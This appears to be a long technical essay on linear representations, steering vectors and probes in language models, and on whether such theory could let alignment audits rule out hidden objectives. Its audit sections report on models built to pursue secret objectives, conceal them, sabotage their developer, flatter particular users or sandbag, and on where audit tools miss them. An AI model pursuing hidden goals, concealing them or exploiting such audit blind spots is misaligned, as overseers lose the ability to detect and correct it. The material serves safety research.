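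Steering vectors and probes are easy to confuse because a computer stores both as lists of $d$ numbers, but Yao and colleagues point out that they transform differently when the coordinates change. If a matrix $A$ transforms the activations, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, while a probe $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$. They also prove that no rule for turning probes into steering vectors works under all such changes unless one chooses an inner product. When we rewrote the toy network's activations $(p,q)$ as $(p-q,\,q)$, both French vectors became $(1,0)$, so adding the probe in those coordinates would have been harmless.

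### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes an inner product for this purpose. The paper starts from three meanings of "linear concept": word pairs that differ by a common vector, a linear probe that measures the concept, and a vector that changes the concept when added. It proves how the three are related in the last layer.

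Let $f(x)$ again be the last-layer activations and $g(y)$ the vector for token $y$. Take a concept that word pairs define, such as the change from male to female in "king" and "queen", and suppose that $g(y_1)-g(y_0)$ is a positive multiple of one vector $w_c$ for all these pairs. By the softmax formula, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are then a positive multiple of $f(x)\cdot w_c$, so $w_c$ measures the concept. A steering vector $v_c$ has to satisfy

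$$v_c\cdot w_c > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_c\cdot w_z = 0 \ \text{ for every concept } z \text{ causally separable from } c .$$

Adding $v_c$ to the activations then raises the log-odds for word pairs that differ in $c$ and leaves them unchanged for pairs that differ in $z$. If the vectors exist, this proves the use clause at the last layer for concepts of this kind.

Concepts are causally separable in this framework if they can take every combination of values. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because one word can't undergo both. "Nothing else" therefore covers only concepts that are separable from the one the vector names. If a user shares a bad poem, a model can't stop flattering them without praising the poem less, so a vector against flattery may also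 reduce praise without violating the use clause.

A causal inner product is one that makes separable concepts perpendicular. If we write it as $\langle w, w'\rangle = w^\top M w'$ for a matrix $M$, then $w_c^\top M w_z = 0$ for separable concepts and $w_c^\top M w_c > 0$. These are exactly the two conditions on a steering vector, with $v_c = M w_c$. In the toy network, the formal probe is $(0,1)$ and the matrix is

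$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} .$$

The causal inner product unifies measuring and steering in the sense that the same matrix turns the French probe into the French steering vector and the formal probe into the formal steering vector.

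To find $M$ for a real model, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a word is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption narrows $M$ to a family with $d$ free numbers, and they choose the inverse of the covariance matrix of the token vectors. They tested the result on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, where word pairs shared a direction for 26 of 27 concepts. After "Long live the", adding enough of the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. In such tests, the odds of "King" against "king" stayed about the same.

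A trained probe may differ from $w_c$. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French could learn to use gender as a clue, whereas a vector computed from word pairs would not. The matrix $M$ would then turn that probe into a steering vector that also changed gender.

Like the softmax formula, the result covers only the last layer and concepts that amount to a choice between next tokens. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness is not such a concept, and that one pair of tokens can correspond to several concepts. At the last layer the model has finished computing, so a vector there can only make some next tokens more likely and others less likely. To change how a model works out its answer, a developer has to intervene at an earlier layer.

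### Right angles that come too easily

Later critics have questioned the evidence that separable concepts are perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* mostly examines a follow-up paper on categories such as "animal" and "mammal", which uses the same inner product. The critics reran the follow-up paper's code with emotion words and found that words for joy were almost perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although one would expect them to point the opposite way. They got much the same result with random categories (one contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly") and with token vectors from an untrained model.

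The predicted geometry appears partly because the causal inner product first rescales the space so that the token vectors vary equally in all directions, which spreads them as far apart as possible. If the tokens are the six letters "a" to "f" and the space has six dimensions, the rescaling can make their vectors exactly perpendicular, and then any invented classification of the letters shows the predicted geometry. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so the angles are only approximately right. But the cosine between two random vectors in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.016 for $d = 4{,}096$, so we would expect a measured cosine of 0.02 between two concepts by chance.

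The abstract calls the orthogonality results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", which seems right for that kind of evidence. But high dimensionality doesn't explain why some related concepts in Park and colleagues' data were clearly not perpendicular. Capitalisation, for example, overlapped with every language pair except French and Spanish, which have similar rules for capital letters. The rise of "queen" was also a real change in the output. The stable odds of "King" against "king" are less impressive, because in thousands of dimensions most vectors would hardly affect any one unrelated pair. A better test of selectivity would look at concepts the vector is likely to disturb, such as "royal" when steering gender.

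### Why linearity matters for causal claims

Without a theorem for the middle layers, researchers have to test whether a network uses a concept. One method, called causal abstraction, starts with a guess about the network's algorithm. Consider the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then names the other one. If the network works this way, transplanting the recorded value from a sentence where the giver is mentioned first should make it answer "Kristi".

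To locate this value, researchers train an invertible function, the alignment map, that converts activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two sentences, convert the results back into activations, and let the network continue. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

Most researchers allow only linear alignment maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs have different activations at every layer, and that some activations at each layer lead to any desired output. Roughly, the activations then identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's answer from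 them. When converting back, it can produce activations that make the later layers give that answer. A perfect score would then be due to the map and would not be evidence of how the network works.

Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on the Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, using sentences like the one about the mango. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy even on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, while linear maps came close to that only on the fully trained model. They say their theorem doesn't guarantee success on new inputs, but they measured these accuracies on examples held back from the maps' training. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain the result, and a test on fresh examples of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.

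If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss concepts that the network uses non-linearly, but if they allow any map, a successful experiment proves nothing. The guarantee would give them a reason to allow only linear maps for the concepts in $\mathcal{C}$. If a linear intervention then failed, they could no longer blame the restriction to linear maps and would have to look for a better linear map or doubt the algorithm. This depends on the use clause, because a network may use a concept non-linearly even when a linear probe can read it.

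The dilemma would remain for concepts outside $\mathcal{C}$. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers who mostly search with linear maps would be unlikely to find one.

### How reliably steering works

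Experiments with steering vectors have given mixed results. In 2024 Tan and colleagues found that a vector's effect varied greatly across inputs, and that reasonable changes to the prompt made steering less reliable for several concepts.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared two ways of finding a direction for a behaviour in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and awareness that a situation is high-stakes. One method trained a probe by logistic regression and used its weights as the direction. The other used the difference of means, which is the average activation with the behaviour minus the average without it.

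Our toy network suggests why the difference of means should usually steer better. If French and English examples are formal equally often, the difference between their averages is exactly $(1,0)$, the right steering vector. But if 80% of the French examples are formal and only 30% of the English ones, the difference is

$$(1,0) + 0.5\,(1,1) = (1.5,\ 0.5) ,$$

and steering with it makes the text more formal as well as more French. The probe $(1,-1)$ remains perfect for detection and wrong for steering. Unbalanced examples can thus spoil a steering vector without any sign of trouble in the probe.

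Bajwa and Poesio scaled every vector so that a strength of 1 moved the average activation without the behaviour to the average activation with it. They first steered the activations while the model read a conversation, and asked it whether the behaviour was present. They scored the effect so that 0 means no effect and 1 means the full difference between conversations with and without the behaviour. They then let the steered model write replies, and had another language model rate these from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and for coherence.

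For deception and high-stakes situations, the probes were better at detection, but the difference-of-means vectors were better at steering. On conversations similar to the training data, the difference-of-means vector for deception had an effect of 1.53 at strength 2, compared with 0.13 for the probe's weights. On a test set of goal-driven lies, the probe's weights shifted the model's judgement slightly in the wrong direction. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, where the best steering vector came from a probe that had learned which tokens to attend to. Bajwa and Poesio suspect their data caused this, because the sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in the last word, and averaging over the whole reply diluted that difference.

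A change in the model's judgement often did not carry over to its behaviour. On unfamiliar conversations, the difference-of-means vector for high stakes changed the judgement by 1.34 at strength 2, but the rating of the model's own replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. Ratings for deception barely changed on either unfamiliar test set. A developer who checked only the model's answers to questions about deception would have greatly overestimated how much control the vector gave them.

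The side effects were worst for sycophancy. At strength 0.5, the difference-of-means vector left the replies coherent, with a rating of 9.67, but hardly changed how sycophantic they were. At strength 1, sycophancy rose from about 1 to 9.71 and coherence fell to 2.88. At strength 2, coherence fell to the minimum of 1. No tested strength made the model sycophantic while keeping its replies coherent.

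These results come from one model, with 24 replies per setting and a judge that nobody had checked against human ratings. All the tests also started from well-behaved examples and tried to induce the behaviour. Developers usually want to suppress a behaviour, which Bajwa and Poesio note would need its own evaluation.

### Detecting, steering and silencing

We can suppress a behaviour by removing its direction from the activations, which we will call silencing. The usual method is to project the activations onto the space perpendicular to some vector. In the toy network, neither of the two French vectors cleanly silences French this way.

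Projecting out the probe vector $(1,-1)$ moves the casual French sentence from $(1,0)$ to $(0.5,\,0.5)$. The French score is now zero, but formality has risen by half a unit, so the later layers could still tell French sentences from English ones. Projecting out the steering vector $(1,0)$ instead moves both formal sentences to $(0,1)$. They are now identical, but $(0,1)$ is one unit of formality and *minus* one unit of French, a combination that no sentence has. Clean removal needs both vectors,

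$$h' = h - (w_c\cdot h)\,v_c \qquad\text{with } w_c\cdot v_c = 1 ,$$

where the probe measures how much French there is and the steering vector takes out that amount. The formal French sentence then moves from $(2,1)$ to $(1,1)$, where the formal English one already is.

Detecting, steering and silencing a behaviour can therefore have different requirements, and this also happens in practice. In some small experiments on refusal and sycophancy, projecting out directions that detected a behaviour and could steer it failed to remove it. A well-known study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, which Yao and colleagues mention, used a single vector both to cause refusal and to remove it. Both worked, and Arditi and colleagues took this as evidence of one refusal direction. However, the vector's length matters only when it is added, not when it is projected out, so the two experiments test different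 claims.

The use clause only partly covers silencing. If it holds at the point $h-\alpha v_c$, it implies that subtracting the vector makes the concept less likely. It doesn't imply that the probability falls to zero, because the network could also produce the behaviour without using this direction, or a later layer could restore what the developer removed. A developer who wants to claim that a model can no longer flatter its users would need a stronger theorem.

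### How far a vector can push

The guarantee covers the activations that training text produces, and a steered activation may not be one of them. Adding $(1,0)$ to the casual French sentence gives $(2,0)$, and no sentence in the toy network has those activations. The read-out clause doesn't cover this point, so a probe the developer uses to check the steering may be wrong there.

The direction of the step can matter as much as its size. On the circle of months, let January be at $(1,0)$, April at $(0,1)$, July at $(-1,0)$ and October at $(0,-1)$. The step from January to April is $(-1,1)$. If this vector always meant "three months later", adding it to July would give October, but the result is $(-2,1)$, more than twice as far from the centre as any month. The geometry clause would exclude "three months later" from the class $\mathcal{C}$ because its vector differs from month to month.

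Large vectors cause a further problem in many language models, which rescale the activations to a roughly fixed length before each component uses them. If a developer adds a perpendicular vector $k$ times as long as the original activations, rescaling shrinks the original part to $1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$ of its former size, which is 45% for $k=2$ and 10% for $k=10$. This weakens everything the model had represented about the prompt, including concepts perpendicular to the steering vector. For an extremely large vector, the output would be practically the same for every prompt.

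The use clause therefore cannot be true for steps of every size in such a model, because large enough steps must change the probabilities of unrelated concepts. This is why we limited it to steps "up to some stated size", and much of the clause's practical value would depend on that limit. Park and colleagues' result avoids the problem because it starts after the last rescaling. The falling coherence in Bajwa and Poesio's experiments fits this explanation, although they did not measure whether the activations had left their normal range.

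A theorem for a middle layer would probably have to tolerate small side effects. For every $h$ in a stated region and every $\alpha$ up to a maximum $\alpha_{\max}$, it might say

$$\big|\,P(z\mid h+\alpha v_c) - P(z\mid h)\,\big| \le \eta .$$

The developer would need $\alpha_{\max}$ to be large enough to change the behaviour. They would also need $\eta$ to be very small, because the model applies the vector at every token. If steering adds a 0.1% chance of a factual error at each token, the chance of at least one added error in a 500-token reply is $1-0.999^{500}$, or about 39%.

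Without a proof, developers can look for side effects by comparing steered and unsteered replies, but they will find only the ones they measure. A proof would rule out side effects on every concept in $\mathcal{C}$ that is causally separable from the target, including many that nobody would have thought to test. But if sarcasm is not in $\mathcal{C}$, a vector that makes the model both more French and more sarcastic is compatible with the proof.

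## Would the proof let an audit rule out a hidden objective?

A probe or a steering vector concerns a concept that somebody has already named. The claim that a model has no hidden objective is harder to support, because it also covers goals that nobody has thought of. The usual evidence is an alignment audit, in which researchers or AI agents search a model for unwanted tendencies. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, Samuel Marks of Anthropic explained that the developer gives the model to the people who are best at finding hidden goals, and "if they fail to find one, that will provide some assurance". The amount of assurance depends on how often they find a hidden goal when there is one.

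### A game with a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude to pursue a secret objective and asked four teams to discover it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, even when this would leave users worse off. Reward models are networks that score an assistant's answers during training in place of human judges.

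Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the three stages of training on Llama 3.3 70B. The model first learned from invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. It was then rewarded for acting on all but five of these biases. Finally, it learned to conceal the objective under questioning. One of the invented biases was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit such flaws, so concealing the objective also served it. The replicated model also exploited the five biases left out of the second stage, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviors it was rewarded for.

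In the original game, the three teams that had the model's weights and samples of its training data all found its objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. One method that worked was to have the model write the user's next message, because it had learned to hide the objective only when speaking as the assistant. Of the messages sampled this way, 1.2% revealed something about the biases. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders to find features associated with the model's objective that were active even during innocuous conversations.

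It is hard to tell from this game how much access to the model's internals helped, because the three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and the fourth team had neither. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to the training data.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic later gave the same game to AI agents. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning. However, the researchers had developed the agents on the same game.

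### Fifty-six hidden behaviours

One planted objective is a small sample. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours are easy to notice, such as flattering every user, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests in policy discussions.

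The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours using either example conversations that showed it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, by one of two methods. The milder method only showed the model good, unrevealing answers, while the stronger one, KTO, also penalised confessions. Using every combination of behaviour, planting method and hiding method produced the 56 models.

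The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if at least one guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box ones, which do not look at activations. With these tools, a second model wrote many varied prompts, and the agent read the audited model's outputs. The most effective one had the audited model continue raw text outside the chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%.

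White-box tools, which read or change activations, did less well. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations, and the agent did slightly worse with them on models with the stronger training. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the success rate overall, to 22.3%, partly because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

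These figures do not show that the information was missing from the activations. For a model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. The agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and never guessed the behaviour, so a proof about the activations wouldn't have helped it.

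### Finding one and ruling one out

The successful audits show that an auditor can find hidden behaviour without the guarantee, though having it would help. One AuditBench model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discusses specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8 of 16, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers then showed the bias. The features would have been useful even if they were incomplete or wrong half the time, because the agent checked the lead by talking to the model.

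An auditor who finds nothing has no lead to confirm. To conclude from this that the model has no hidden objective, the auditor needs three things:

1. The completeness clause, so that no objective can be stored in a form that the tools cannot read.
2. A list of concepts to check, on which the auditor would recognise the signs of an objective.
3. Inputs on which the objective is active.

The proof could supply only the first. The theorem is about a named class $\mathcal{C}$, but that doesn't supply the second, because a class can have a million members, and most of them would be harmless by themselves, as the programming features were.

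The third is easy to overlook. Another AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped to expose it. Most of them read activations from a fixed set of 50 generic prompts, and they probably failed because such prompts rarely trigger the behaviour. A tool that made the model write its own user messages exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. Even a perfect read-out of every concept in the network would show nothing unusual on 50 conversations with other people.

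In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a game in which the auditor also had to clear innocent models. Three of the five models had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, but none had learned to hide it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and a human auditor then had two hours to judge all five.

He identified every model correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic at over 97%, but for the two innocent models he could say only that the chance was below 50%, because they had also shown some suspicious behaviour. The automated agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs in its summaries, because clear examples of sabotage got lost among thousands of conversations, so a developer who had read only the summaries would have cleared the other two.

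### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden objective. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have one. Assume the audit raises no false alarms and catches 90% of the hidden objectives that the models represent linearly.

If the completeness clause is true, all 100 objectives are of this kind. The audit catches 90 of them and misses 10, so 910 models pass. The chance that a model that passes has a hidden objective is then $10/910$, or about 1.1%.

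Now suppose that 30 of the 100 objectives are not represented linearly, and the audit misses all of those. It catches 90% of the other 70, which is 63, and misses 37. The chance after a clean audit is then $37/937$, or about 4%. In general, if the prior chance is $p$ and the audit catches a share $s$ of all objectives,

$$P(\text{objective}\mid\text{clean audit}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{1-p\,s} .$$

So completeness would reduce the remaining risk by a factor of about 3.6. Better probes cannot make up for a lack of completeness, because even if the audit caught all 70 linear objectives, the other 30 would still pass, leaving a chance of $30/930$, or 3.2%.

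The same formula applies when the other two requirements fail. Suppose completeness holds, but the auditor's list covers only 80% of objectives and the test inputs activate half of those. The audit then catches $0.8\times 0.5\times 0.9 = 36\%$ of hidden objectives, and a clean result leaves a 6.6% chance that the model has one. This developer has a proof of completeness but is less able to rule out a hidden objective than the developer above, who has no proof but has a full list and the right inputs.

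A clean audit with the 58% success rate measured for AuditBench's best tool would reduce the 10% to 4.5%. The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. A clean audit at that rate would leave 8.0%. These figures illustrate the formula and are not estimates for a current audit, because a more capable agent would probably do better than Claude Haiku 4.5.

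It is also hard to establish that $s$ is high. To lower the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 0.1%, an audit would have to catch about 99.1% of such objectives. If an auditor solved all 56 AuditBench models, and the models were independent, the developer could be 95% confident that the success rate was above about 95%. But the models share 14 behaviours, and with only 14 independent successes, that lower bound falls to about 81%. Both calculations also depend on planted behaviours being representative of real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of the network, which may make their models easier to audit than a model whose faults emerged more diffusely.

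Allowing for false alarms changes the meaning of a clean result only slightly. If the audit wrongly flagged 20% of the innocent models, the chance of a hidden objective after a clean result would be 1.4% instead of 1.1%. But only a third of the flagged models would have a hidden objective, so the auditor would need some way to check each alarm. False alarms do occur in real audits. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* studied models that deliberately underperform on tests. Researchers tried to bring out the models' full ability and treated a jump in the score as a sign of sandbagging, but the scores of innocent models sometimes rose too.

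### How much weight developers give to internal evidence

Developers already include evidence from activations in the system cards for new models, though they rely on it less than a reader of interpretability research might expect. Anthropic reported that it had "experimented with" three kinds of tool in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6: sparse autoencoder features, activation oracles (models that describe another model's activations in words), and attribution graphs (which trace how internal features contribute to an output).

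Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about the newer, more capable Claude Mythos Preview, uses white-box evidence to supplement a mainly behavioural argument about earlier models. Anthropic argues that models up to Opus 4.6 were not good enough at covert action to hide a coherent goal through months of heavy use, so a dangerous goal should have left warning signs, and nobody saw any. It adds that it is "further reassured" by the "limited amount" of white-box investigation it has done on recent models. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle avoid detection by not acting at all, or by acting only in ways that stay unnoticed for many months, but considers this very unlikely for those earlier models.

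The overall verdict for Mythos Preview is that the risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". That verdict also depends on monitoring and security measures that are meant to work if the model attempts something harmful. This structure seems right for evidence of this strength, since the argument doesn't depend on the white-box work having ruled out a hidden objective.

The interpretability work on Mythos Preview mostly looked for what was present in the model, rather than trying to show that something was absent. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the methods, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and used it to study why the model behaved as it did. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking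 the rules* quotes Anthropic as "fairly confident" that the model's worst behaviour was an attempt to complete the user's task by unwanted means and did not serve an unrelated hidden goal. That claim covers only behaviour people had already seen, so it is narrower and much easier to support than the claim that the model has no such goal.

Some readers think even the existing verdicts are too strong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card's thoroughness and openness about its limits, but objects that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. Activation tools might detect such reasoning, and a clean result from them would be stronger evidence with the completeness clause.

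### Completeness is false as a universal claim

Completeness is the clause with known counterexamples. The circles for days and months, which can follow from a symmetry in the data, are one example, and Lee and colleagues list several more from language models. GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B arrange numbers in a spiral for two-digit addition, and Llama 3 70B arranges the elements of the periodic table in a spiral. A proof could still hold for a particular network, but only if the network had no such features or the theorem allowed for them.

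A toy version of the concentric representation in older networks shows what an auditor could miss. A network stores two-letter sequences in two activations, one for A and one for B. The first letter adds 1 to its activation and the second letter adds 0.1. The four possible sequences are then

$$AA=(1.1,\,0),\quad AB=(1,\,0.1),\quad BA=(0.1,\,1),\quad BB=(0,\,1.1) .$$

These points lie on one straight line, in that order. A linear probe can tell whether the first letter is A, because AA and AB are together at one end. But it can't tell whether the second letter is A, because AA and BA are the first and third points on the line, and no threshold separates them from the other two. The activations are still an exact sum of an amount of A and an amount of B. Those amounts encode the order of the letters, so an auditor who checks only which letters are present would miss it.

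A weaker theorem could allow a remainder $r(x)$ and limit what it does:

$$h(x)=\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}c(x)\,v_c+r(x),\qquad \big|\,P(B\mid h(x))-P(B\mid h(x)-r(x))\,\big|\le\eta$$

for every set $B$ of possible next tokens. Whatever the remainder contains, deleting it hardly changes the output. If $\eta$ is 0.0001 and the bound holds at every step of a 500-token reply, the remainder can change the chance of any property of the reply by at most $500\times 0.0001$, or 5%. An objective with a larger effect would have to act through concepts in the class.

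The spirals would violate this bound on arithmetic text, because deleting them would presumably make the network's sums wrong. The theorem would still be useful, since a developer could prove the bound for other text and examine the exceptions separately. Even without a proof, researchers could find where their list of concepts is inadequate by deleting the remainder and looking for inputs on which the output changes.

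Another weaker result would prove that most objectives are represented linearly. In the calculation above, raising that share from 70% to 90% lowers the chance of a hidden objective after a clean audit from 4% to 2.1%. But a theorem that 90% of a network's features are linear would not show that 90% of objectives are, because objectives might be concentrated in the other 10% of features.

If a suitable form of completeness did hold, it would also help rule out alternative lists of features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of a few features from a long list, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that the list is then essentially unique. Any shorter list that still describes all the activations exactly needs at least twice as many features for some inputs. An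 auditor would not need to worry that a different, equally good list contained the suspicious concept.

Peng and colleagues' second theorem is that, under their assumptions, sparse autoencoders of increasing size recover the most common features in the data first. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors for search and similar tasks, with autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in an autoencoder of roughly 4,000 reappeared in every larger one, which supports the theory. But a feature that is active only when the model pursues a rare objective would be among the last recovered, so an audit using an autoencoder of any practical size might miss it.

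The remedy is to train the autoencoder on text that often mentions the objective. Marks and colleagues did this in their interpretability audit with existing documents about reward models, but an auditor who doesn't know the objective cannot choose such documents.

### Is an objective a concept at all?

The guarantee applies to concepts, which are properties of a single input. An objective shows up in a model's behavior across many inputs, and a network can have one without representing it. We have so far assumed that a network could represent a hidden objective with a direction, but that may not hold.

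Consider two shopping assistants whose activations at some layer are $h=(u,m)$, where $u$ is how well a product suits the customer and $m$ is the shop's profit on it. Both networks need $m$ because they also answer questions from the accounts department. The later layers rank products for the customer by

$$\text{first model: } u \qquad\qquad \text{second model: } u+2m .$$

The second model favours the shop and never mentions it. The two models have identical activations at this layer, and the completeness clause holds for both, with the same two harmless concepts. No probe on this layer, linear or not, can distinguish them, because the objective is in the weights of later layers.

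The auditor could find the difference by changing $m$ alone and checking whether the recommendations change. The use clause makes such experiments more trustworthy, but the auditor would also need to know how strongly each concept affects each kind of decision. The search is much longer when a rule has two conditions, as in the AuditBench model that flatters users who are Anthropic researchers and ask for feedback. With 10,000 concepts, there are about 50 million pairs to test, plus any larger combinations.

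A model that plans for its objective, or has to conceal it, may well represent it too. The best evidence comes from Sheshadri and colleagues' replication of Marks and colleagues' model. They found a feature that was active when the model inserted country populations, used needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. The feature was also active on the invented documents, which listed these habits as ways to please reward models. The habits have little else in common, so the feature looks like a direction that represents the objective. It would have been hard to recognise in an audit, though, because in the original Llama it responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. They did not run an auditing game, so they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

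Concealment in the same model seems to be more spread out. The forum post *When are concealment features learned* discusses an analysis that found 43 features that were consistently more active when the model was hiding something. They include one that the original Llama lacked and others related to giving compliments or standard descriptions of itself. An auditor looking for a single concealment direction might capture some of this, but most of these features would seem unremarkable individually.

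The planted objective may also be unusually easy to represent, because the model learned about it from documents that described it in words. In AuditBench, white-box tools helped most on models that had learned from such documents and hardly at all on models that had learned from example conversations. One explanation is that both groups learned the behaviour, but only the models trained on documents also acquired a concept of it. The result could also arise because documents leave traces that are easy to bring out by other means, and black-box tools did best on the same models.

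*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* similarly raises the possibility that a real model that underperforms on purpose might not think of itself as doing so. Whether a model with a real hidden objective would have a concept of that objective probably depends on how the objective arose. If training rewarded certain behaviour and the model never needed to reason about the pattern, there may be no direction for "my objective", even if the objective involves only familiar things like profit and praise. The completeness clause could be true of such a network, and an auditor who checked every concept on the list would still have to work out how the network uses them.

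## Would the proof hold on inputs unlike the training data?

The read-out clause bounds the average error over the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A developer wants to rely on the probe after deployment, when the inputs follow a different distribution $\mathcal{Q}$ because users ask new questions and programs send documents in new formats. Whether the proof still helps depends on how $\mathcal{Q}$ differs from $\mathcal{D}$.

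### How far an average reaches

Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probabilities of the input $x$ under $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{Q}$, and let $L(x)$ be the probe's loss on $x$. If every input that can occur under $\mathcal{Q}$ can also occur under $\mathcal{D}$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{Q}}[L] = \sum_x q(x)L(x) = \sum_x \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)L(x) \;\le\; B\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[L], \qquad B = \max_x \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} .$$

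The new error is at most the largest density ratio $B$ times the old error. Suppose records of AI agents using tools make up 0.2% of the training text, and a developer deploys the model only for this kind of work. Each record is then 500 times as frequent as in training. If the old error was 0.1%, the bound allows a new error of 50%.

The read-out clause can be true even if the probe is wrong on half of the agent records. For example, if a million training inputs include 2,000 agent records and the probe is wrong on 1,000 inputs, all 1,000 errors could be on agent records.

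Ratios far above 500 are also easy to reach because texts are long. If each token can be 1% more likely in deployment than in training, the ratio for a text of 1,000 tokens can be as high as $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, which puts the bound on the new error above 100%. A developer could get a smaller ratio by comparing the activations and labels that the texts produce, since the probe's loss depends on nothing else. But estimating density ratios in thousands of dimensions is difficult too.

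There is no bound for an input with $p(x)=0$. Sensible text may never have a probability of exactly zero, but a ratio of $10^{20}$ is no more useful. If such inputs make up 2% of what the model sees in deployment, the probe could be wrong on all of them. Even an overall error of 2% could be serious, because the model might deceive in exactly these unfamiliar situations.

The worst-case version of the clause does better here because it bounds the error on each input in a set $S$. The error on these inputs stays below $\varepsilon$ even if their frequencies change. The bound would cover the agent records if they were in $S$, but not inputs outside $S$.

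### Two probes that agree on all the data

If a network has three activations and the third is zero on every training input, a probe with weights $(1,0,0)$ and a probe with weights $(1,0,5)$ give the same score on all of those inputs, because the 5 is always multiplied by zero. On a new input with activations $(1,0,-1)$, the first probe's score is 1 and the second's is $1-5=-4$. If a score above zero means "deceptive", only the first probe labels this input deceptive.

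Testing on more examples from $\mathcal{D}$ would not reveal the difference, and if one probe satisfies the read-out clause, so does the other. The usual training methods would produce $(1,0,0)$, because they penalise large weights and a weight on a coordinate that never varies does not improve the fit. This preference for small weights provides no evidence about the new input. If the concept depends on the third coordinate there, the simpler probe is wrong.

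In a real network the third coordinate would probably vary a little. If it stays within 0.01 of zero in training, the two scores never differ by more than 0.05 there, and the probes still agree on nearly every training input. They disagree when an unusual input moves that coordinate much further from zero than the training inputs did.

### Which distribution is the training distribution?

A modern assistant has several training distributions, although we have written $\mathcal{D}$ as if there were only one. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text that people wrote. In instruction tuning, it learns from example conversations. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The distribution of texts therefore changes during this stage as the model changes.

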